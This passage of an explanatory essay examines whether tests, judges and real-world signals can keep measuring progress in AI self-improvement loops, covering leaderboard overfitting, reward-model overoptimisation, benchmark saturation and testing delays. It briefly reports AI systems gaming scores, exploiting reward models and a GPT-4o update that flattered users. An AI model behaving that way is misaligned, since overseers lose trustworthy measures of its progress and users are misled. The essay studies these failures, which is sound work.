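The trick works because the final submission depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test. If someone chooses all k submissions before seeing any score, the largest error on a test with n questions is on the order of √(log(k)/n). If each submission can depend on the exact scores of earlier ones, the error can be on the order of √(k/n) in the worst case. For 100 submissions and 10,000 questions, the error is about 0.02 in the first case and up to about 0.10 in the second.

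The owner of a test can do better by controlling what the scores reveal. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) proved that the number of adaptive questions that can be answered accurately from a sample grows exponentially with the sample's size. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the bounds with methods from data privacy, which limit how much any single example can influence an answer. But the exponential result needs an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² such questions from a sample of n examples.

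*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gets around this obstacle by answering fewer questions. It is designed for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A submission that beats the previous best by a set margin receives its own score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Any other submission receives the previous best score. With a margin of 5 points, the random guesser above would learn nothing after its first attempt, because none of its sets would score near 55%.

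The proof bounds how much information can leak. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are. This leaves few possible histories for a competitor to exploit. The gate in AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites. A list of which seven passed carries about 34 bits, roughly as much information as seven random letters, so a proposer that saw nothing else would have little to overfit with.

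The table shows how the worst-case error grows on a test of 10,000 questions. It leaves out constant factors, so only the growth along each row is meaningful.

| Submissions | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen in advance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adaptive, with exact scores | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | No useful limit |
| Adaptive, with the Ladder | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

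The Ladder keeps a test usable almost indefinitely, but it hides small gains. By the same formula, reducing its error to 0.01, about the average accepted gain in AIDE², would take about 4.6 million questions for 100 submissions, compared with 46,000 if nobody adapted to the scores. A loop that advances in many small steps therefore can't rely on this method alone. The TRUST gate had a similar trade-off.

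*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data a Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company running 100 agents at once with separate feedback would need about 100 times as many questions as for one agent. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that compares each submission with the whole leaderboard, regardless of who sent it, and a company could apply that version to all its agents together.

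These are worst cases, and most competitors don't attack the leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt designed an attack to create as much bias as possible, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder stayed close to the true scores. But when they replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent. A self-improvement loop probably falls between the deliberate attack and the ordinary competition. Its agents mostly try to do the task, though some, like a few of Anthropic's automated researchers, try to game the score.

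All of this concerns overfitting to particular questions, which new questions of the same kind can fix. But if a test leaves out something important, adding 10,000 more questions of the same kind won't fix that.

### Does retraining a judge remove the drift?

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to judge the results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable as a language model is optimised against it. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

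The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. When the model simply generated n answers and the judge picked the best, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

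Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how strongly the judge's errors lower the result. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the judge chooses among about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it falls to about 1.16. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

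Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. Independent bell-curve errors would not have made the gold score fall, so the errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

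A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the judge more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. This is encouraging for self-improvement, because a stronger system may not make its judge uninformative any faster. But these models only wrote answers to instructions. They could not read the judge's code or search its logs for weaknesses, as a modern agent might.

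Larger judges and more data raised the peak. How much more data helps is the subject of recent work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that, if the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the real gain from M comparisons is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the largest KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is large and p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ, which is only 38% more. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

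The bound covers only a single round from a fixed starting point, whereas a refreshed loop starts each round from a better system. If each new system's answers varied in quality as much as the first system's, ten rounds with 1,000 new comparisons each could gain up to 39σ, while one round with all 10,000 comparisons could gain at most 4.5σ. Frequent small refreshes would then be far better than one large one. But the theorem doesn't imply that the variation will last, and in practice it may not.

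Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refreshes directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model against a judge. In each of four rounds, the current model answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new judge and optimised the model against it.

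Retraining the judge narrowed the gap between its score and the gold score from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. With retrained judges, it stayed positive at the same distance. But most variants gained little after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The flattening is weak evidence of a cap because the model had only 410 million parameters and may have been near its best possible performance. In the most successful variant, the model also restarted from the same point each round, so only changes to the judge carried over.

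That last detail is a problem for self-improvement, because a loop is supposed to build on its latest version. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, partly because its answers had lost their variety. Starting from a blend of the old and new models gave steady improvement but could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong. None of these variants had a gate, so each round built on the previous one even when it had gone badly. With a gate based on a reliable outside check, the loop could have returned to an earlier version, which is another reason to keep an archive.

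Each refresh also took more computing than the last, because the best judges were trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The tenth judge would need ten times as much training data as the first. This overhead rises slowly, though, and a judge usually accounts for a small part of the total computing.

### Can the judge improve along with the system?

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, every new judge learned from the gold model, whose answers were correct by definition. A real loop has no gold model. Developers can buy new human ratings, as they already do, or the system can try to improve its own judge.

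A co-evolving evaluator improves together with the system it scores. In each round, the system learns to pass the current tests, and the evaluator then looks for tasks on which the system still fails. In principle, the tests get harder as fast as the system gets better, so they never stop being informative. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing images, work similarly: one network makes fake photographs while another learns to spot them, and each forces the other to improve. But the second network also sees real photographs, which show what the fakes should look like. A loop that judges business plans or research proposals may have no equivalent reference examples.

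Self-made data can still help somewhat. Wolf and colleagues mention earlier work that improved a judge's results on a benchmark for reward models by repeatedly training it on artificially generated preferences. That work did not examine overoptimisation, so the judge might still have failed once a system began to exploit it.

Co-evolution also makes progress hard to see. If the tests always get harder, a system might score 50% in both the first round and the tenth, whether it has improved enormously or the evaluator has only found stranger questions. Keeping old versions of the system and running them on the new tests can partly solve this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did something similar in January 2026, when it revised its task collection and re-tested 14 models. Its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5 could handle rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4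 fell by 57%. Neither model had changed, so most of the difference came from the new tasks and from chance.

Re-testing does not catch mistakes that the system and its judge share. Suppose 100 proposed changes each contain a serious fault, and a judge misses 20 of them. If three judges make independent mistakes, fewer than one of the 100 faults gets past all three. But if 15 of the 20 are faults that no judge built by the loop can recognise, about 15 get through whether there are three judges or 300. The loop builds on whatever passes, so over time the faults left in the system are mainly ones its judges cannot detect, and these do not lower its score.

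The self-trained model that learned to answer 0 to every question is a small example. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, so a model from another developer may be a better check than ten more copies of the same one. Giving judges different information can help even more. For instance, a test writer that sees a program's specification but not its code cannot copy a misunderstanding from the code. It can still misread the specification the same way the programmer did, particularly if both are copies of one model.

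### How fast do tests saturate, and what do new ones cost?

A test can also become useless because the system gets nearly everything right. MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to genetics, lasted about four years. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best score was 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, and that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much higher. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lasted 14 months. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

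When a test like this saturates, the high scores can reflect real progress. But choosing between two versions that both score near the top still requires a harder test.

METR's task collection shows how much work making new tests takes. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, for a total of 228, and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or changed 68 of the 170 old tasks. Some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to reward-hack. By April, Lee was already describing the collection as close to saturation. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

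Longer tasks would narrow the range, but METR's method also requires timing people on the tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than $1 million. Those 3,200 hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, so most of the estimate reflects the higher price of specialists. METR had already begun to economise in January, when it had human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

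A million dollars is a small expense for companies that spend billions a year on outside data, but time may be a tighter constraint. By METR's measure, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled about every four months. A person working full-time needs about four months to finish a 700-hour task, so once models can complete tasks that long, their limit doubles in the time a person takes to finish one. If models start at 30 hours and the trend continues, they will reach 700 hours in about 18 months.

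But a gate only has to identify the better of two versions, and for many tasks a program can do this without timing a person on the task. METR's costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of the loop's own tests. They are more relevant to outside checks on whether the loop is still making real progress, because those checks need a scale that doesn't depend on the loop. Companies could end up with too few good tests for detecting drift, even if they have plenty of cheap ones for choosing changes.

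### Can AI systems build the tests?

If an improved system can build harder tests as quickly as it outgrows them, the slowdown from proxy drift stays constant. METR looked into this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tasks that included designing new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a purer test of judgement.

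Even so, the designs are improving. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar must have been lower than what METR would actually find useful. A few verbal grades also can't establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

METR also set a demanding standard, because its researchers want evaluations that reveal something they don't already know how to measure. A loop often needs much less. For example, if the loop has overfitted its programming problems, a model can write new ones with checkable solutions. But it takes the kind of judgement METR was testing to notice that the whole collection leaves out something important, such as whether the code is easy to maintain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of updating the proxy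 relies on a person for that kind of judgement.

AI systems will therefore probably take over some of the work well before they take over all of it, and the part left to people could matter a great deal. In the earlier loop, each new test takes twice as much work as the last. Suppose AI systems double their speed every cycle, and so keep up with their share of the work, but people get no faster.

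| AI's share of the work at first | First refresh | Fifth refresh | Tenth refresh | Total rounds for ten cycles | Average real gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 rounds | 32 | 1,024 | 2,096 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 2 rounds | 5 | 104 | 273 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 2 rounds | 2.3 | 12 | 90 | 3.0 |
| All | 2 rounds | 2 | 2 | 70 | 3.8 |

Automating 90% of the work makes the ten cycles almost eight times as fast, but the tenth refresh still takes 104 rounds, nearly all of them spent on the work people do. Automating 99% delays the problem by three or four cycles.

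The result depends on the human part doubling as well. It would if people had to attempt every task themselves, because longer tasks take them longer. If they only had to decide which abilities a new test should cover, their part might take about as long for the tenth test as for the first, and the tax would hardly rise. But to decide well, they would need to understand what the system can now do, and that may get harder as it improves.

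## Can physical tests, exact checks and market results replace benchmarks?

A loop could avoid much of the work of building benchmarks by taking its scores from physical tests, exact checks or market results. Nobody has to write an answer key to check a number's factors, time a faster program or count sales. The quickest results are usually also the hardest for a system to inflate, but those closest to what people care about tend to be slow and easy to misread. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates.

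| Signal | Usual wait for a result | How the score can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof or factored number | Seconds | The question may not be worth answering |
| Running time or training cost | Minutes to weeks | The saving may shrink or vanish in the larger system |
| Laboratory measurement | Days to months | The measured quantity may not be the one that matters |
| Driving | Months to years | Serious failures may be too rare to show up |
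| Sales | Weeks to years | Customers may pay for reasons other than quality |

### Exact checks

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The record for public RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI agents, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, using Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the 896-bit factorization took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, which works out at roughly 1,100 chips running at once.

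Anyone can check the answer in almost no time by multiplying the two 135-digit primes given in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Part of the check can be done by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. A system can't pass this check by flattering the grader or submitting many guesses.

The record is still an imperfect measure of ability, because more chips can raise it as well as better algorithms. If a loop used the length of the factored number as its score, renting extra hardware would count as self-improvement. The cost of factoring is a better score. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how agents and cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and also cut the cost of forging signatures.

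Proof checkers such as Lean provide exact checks for mathematics, since they accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. But they can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem written without allowing for this can have a valid proof but the wrong meaning. A loop scored by the number of theorems it proves could also fill a library with trivial facts like 2 + 3 = 5.

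### Which questions are worth answering?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies are using problem-solving as a benchmark when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

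For generations, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely do it without inventing new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until it fitted into a textbook. An AI system can deliver the solution without the simplification, and perhaps without any insight that people can use. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the proxy tracked the goal only as long as humans did the solving.

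In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn says AI proofs are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, even when they are correct and contain new ideas. He compares them with Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if that proof is valid, it has had little impact, because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it. Cohn also argues that someone who lacks understanding will usually ask the wrong question. A non-mathematician, for example, is unlikely to request the most helpful answer. An exact check cannot correct this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the question.

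Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes that the proxy has failed, arguing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully understand. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

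Exact checks leave little drift when the goal is a system that proves theorems, because a solved problem is a direct sample of that ability. But a system meant to do good research also has to pick good problems, and there is no exact check for that. An AI research loop faces the same difficulty whenever it has to decide which experiment to run next.

### Faster parts and healthier patients

Running time is nearly as hard to fake as a factorisation, provided somebody measures the whole system. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its agent AlphaEvolve, which rewrites programs and keeps the better versions, had sped up a kernel used to train the Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. Adding up kernel scores would therefore badly overstate a loop's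 progress. Some of the kernels in the AIDE² study ran fast on their own but failed inside a complete model.

Lower training cost is also weaker evidence of improvement than lower running time. A faster kernel should produce the same numbers as the old one (up to rounding), so a program can confirm that nothing else has changed. But a cheaper way of training produces a different model, and the company needs benchmarks again to find out whether that model is as good as the old one.

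Laboratory measurements have a similar limit. An AI system can't persuade an instrument to change its reading, but the quantity being measured may be a proxy for something else. Doctors used to prescribe certain drugs after heart attacks because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. The measurements of heart rhythm were accurate, but an AI system that designed drugs to improve them would have scored very well with harmful drugs, and it would have needed a trial with patients to discover the harm.

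In a noisy laboratory screen of 10,000 compounds, the top score is also partly due to chance. This is easier to fix, because researchers can measure the leading compounds again.

### How many trials does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Some systems are useful only if they almost never fail, and this makes real-world testing slow even when the results are perfectly honest. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the test needs

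n ≈ 3/p

trials without a failure. A rate of one in 100 takes 300 clean trials and a rate of one in a million takes 3 million. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7/p.

The United States, for example, has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse, or about 380 million with one death. Waymo's taxis had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to compare over that distance, but a single test of the death rate would take about as many miles as the fleet has driven in its entire history.

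A self-improvement loop would need such a test for every new version. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week takes 48 weeks to cover 240 million miles. A company that updates its software every month could never collect enough evidence about one version before replacing it. It would have to rely on a proxy again, either by pooling results from different versions, which assumes that the updates did no harm, or by selecting on more frequent events, such as hard braking, or on performance in a simulator.

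Averages can also hide a failure confined to one setting. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, for the second time that year.

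The low crash rate and the ban are compatible because the relevant trials are encounters with construction zones, not miles driven. If, for illustration, a car meets a freeway closure once every million miles, the fleet would meet 270 closures in 270 million miles. Even if it handled all of them correctly, we could only conclude from the 3/p rule that it fails at fewer than about one in 90. Waymo also says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a gate that counted injuries per mile would have given these drives a perfect score, but a regulator who watched what the cars did reached a different conclusion.

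### What do sales measure?

A company can raise revenue without offering anything better, so sales are an imperfect measure of value. They are some evidence of it, because customers spend their own money and may care about things that no test designer thought of. But a chatbot can persuade people to buy what they don't need, and a supplier can keep customers whose data is hard to move elsewhere. If a supplier with 100 such customers raises its price by 10% while letting quality slip, and only five leave, its revenue still rises by 4.5%, and a loop that selected for revenue would keep the change.

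User approval has already misled OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model flattered its users. OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the training signal, and users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but the company gave more weight to the trials. Market results can eventually correct such errors if dissatisfied customers are free to leave. They are more reliable when the company also tracks refunds and returning customers, although a self-improvement loop could learn to influence those too.

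Software development offers the best economic evidence on how far a convenient measure of output can diverge from later results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main program.

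| Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 times | 3.9 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

Progress would look revolutionary if measured in lines of code, but finished releases rose by 30% with all three kinds of tool. Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, so the gain in releases was 17% as large as the gain in commits. With autocomplete alone, it was 28% as large, because commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. Sceptics would predict this decline, but we can't tell from two values whether the share will level off.

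Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for missing human effort. If the two have equal weight in one stage of the work, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% as long as human effort stayed the same. This ceiling comes from a bottleneck rather than drift, so better tests wouldn't remove it, but automating the later stages might.

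Results after release were less encouraging. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience increased. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

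*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a single mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The firm reached the target in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, whereas Goodhart's law would lead us to expect engineers to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

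The downside appeared in code review, which the target didn't cover. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. This makes the flat reversal rate harder to interpret, because engineers reverse a change only when they notice a fault. Ten months of data also can't show whether a design will be hard to maintain in three years. Still, most of the gain looks real by the checks available to He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

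The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that pull requests at least doubled, but only Demirer and colleagues followed the work to releases and users. A company that scored a self-improving coding agent by pull requests would therefore have some evidence that the score reflects useful code, but much less evidence that it reflects products people want. Neither study involved thousands of rounds of automated selection, which would put far more pressure on the measure than a manager's email.

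### What does a fixed delay rule out?

Even accurate results from roads, clinics and markets take time to arrive, and this delay affects the kind of growth a loop can achieve. The growth equation in the first section treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately speeds up the next. With an exponent above 1, capability then reaches infinity at a definite date, called a singularity. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this result depends on leaving out the generation time, which is the time taken to go round the loop once.

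If every cycle takes at least T months, a loop completes at most t/T cycles in t months. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however quickly the gains per cycle increase.

Very fast growth remains possible all the same. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current level:

| Cycles completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
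|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles each cycle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Each cycle adds the square | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

The first row shows exponential growth, and the second eventually overtakes every exponential. In continuous time, the second row's squaring rule would make capability infinite just as the first cycle ends, whereas with a fixed delay capability has only doubled by then.

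By Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many cycles take a finite total time and their gains add up to an infinite total. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛... months meet the first condition because they total two months. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼... months do not, because their total grows without limit even though each cycle is shorter than the last. If the first condition holds, even a modest gain, such as one point per cycle, is enough. The singularity comes from shortening the cycles, and bigger gains cannot make up for cycles that stop getting shorter.

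A delay can prevent a singularity but still allow an enormous expansion. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite in month 8. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than one month, because each new version needs a month of real-world testing. Efficiency then rises 64-fold by month 8 and keeps doubling every month. By the end of the second year, it has risen about 4 million-fold in total, if nothing else gets in the way.

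Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. An agent can already redesign the code around its own model in seconds, but Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips takes decades. If the generation time levels off and each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a faster exponential until some other limit slows it.

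The 3/p rule implies that generation time may even get longer when failures are rare. Suppose each version of a driving system fails half as often as the last, the first fails once in a million miles, and the fleet drives a million miles a week. Confirming the first version's failure rate takes 3 weeks, the second's 6, the third's 12, the fourth's 24 and the fifth's 48. Total testing time roughly doubles with each version, so miles between failures grow only in proportion to the time spent. To keep the cycle at three weeks, the company would have to double its fleet for every version.

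A loop can keep running while it waits for its slowest signal, by selecting on quick checks every hour and correcting those checks once a year with results from the road or the market. The delay then limits how often anyone can correct the drift, so faster chips help only up to a point, as with the earlier loop that had to wait ten weeks for its customers.

Mathematics and parts of programming avoid this limit because their exact checks take seconds and stay reliable with repeated use. Progress there could be much faster than in other fields. Ord points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might not make a system good at work whose quality no program can score. A loop could also be dangerous without a singularity. If it ran ten times as fast as human researchers and never accelerated further, it would still make a decade of their progress each year.

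## Has benchmark progress in machine learning carried over to new data and real work?

For decades, machine-learning researchers ran a slow version of a self-improvement loop by hand. They changed a model, measured it on a shared test, built on whatever scored best and went back to the same test. This repeated selection mostly doesn't seem to have spoiled the old benchmarks, which is the best historical argument against inevitable drift. The evidence is strong for image recognition but much weaker for language models and paid work.

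### Levels, rankings and trends

Benchmark scores can match real performance in level, in how they rank systems, or in trend over time, and people often cite one kind of match as if it proved another. Suppose five successive versions of a system score from 50 to 90 on a benchmark, and someone also measures how well each version does real work.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
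| Benchmark score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Real score if the gap is constant | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Real score if 80% of each gain carries over | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 |
| Real score if each real gain is half the last | 30 | 38 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

In all three cases, the benchmark overstates real performance but gives the correct ranking, even when real progress is about to stop. Only the trends distinguish the cases. If the gap is constant, each new benchmark point is a full point of real progress, and drift causes a one-off loss of 20 points. If 80% of each gain carries over, the gap grows from 20 points to 28, and drift slows real progress. If the real gains keep halving, the gap has already reached 45 points and the real score can never pass 46, so drift limits how far real progress can go.

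A constant gap is therefore evidence against proxy drift stopping the loop. A widening gap could mean that drift either slows the loop or stops it. It points to stopping only if new benchmark gains bring less and less real progress, at a rate that would eventually leave almost none.

### New pictures for old tests

In CIFAR-10, a model must sort tiny pictures into ten categories. ImageNet uses larger photographs and a thousand categories. After researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each test for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from a decade of research. The table compares the strongest model on each original test with an older method that does not use deep networks.

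| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Gap in points | Gap on a bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, strongest | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By one measure, the drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. At the top, models with nearly equal scores changed places. The model in first place fell to third, and one that had been 0.4 points behind it rose from fourth to first.

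On average, each extra point on the original test came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. Later models had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the original test images, so if much of their advantage came from overfitting, these slopes should have been below 1.

The slopes make the result look slightly better than it is, because percentages bunch up near 100%. A bell-curve (or probit) scale corrects for this by converting 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to about 2. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their data better on this scale. On it, the CIFAR-10 gap is the same for the older method and the strongest model, and the ImageNet gap is slightly wider for the strongest model. Nearly all the progress therefore carried over, but the gains on the new data were no larger than those on the original tests.

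Recht and colleagues think the drop came mainly from slightly harder pictures. They asked crowd workers which pictures showed a given category and used the answers to build three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets. Compared with the original test, models scored on average 2.1 points higher on the set that workers found clearest and 11.8 points lower on the set designed to match the original's clarity.

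In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of that drop to noise in the crowd workers' answers. Some pictures looked clearer than they were because the few workers who saw them happened to agree, so the "matched" set was harder than the original. This error in building the new test was a case of regressional Goodhart. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

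### Thousands of entries on one leaderboard

Reusing the test might also have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues could not rule this out, because the resulting drop on new data would look the same as a drop caused by a slightly harder test. To tell the two apart, researchers need a second test drawn at random from the same data. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, creates one for every competition by splitting the test data. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and their scores on the private part only at the end.

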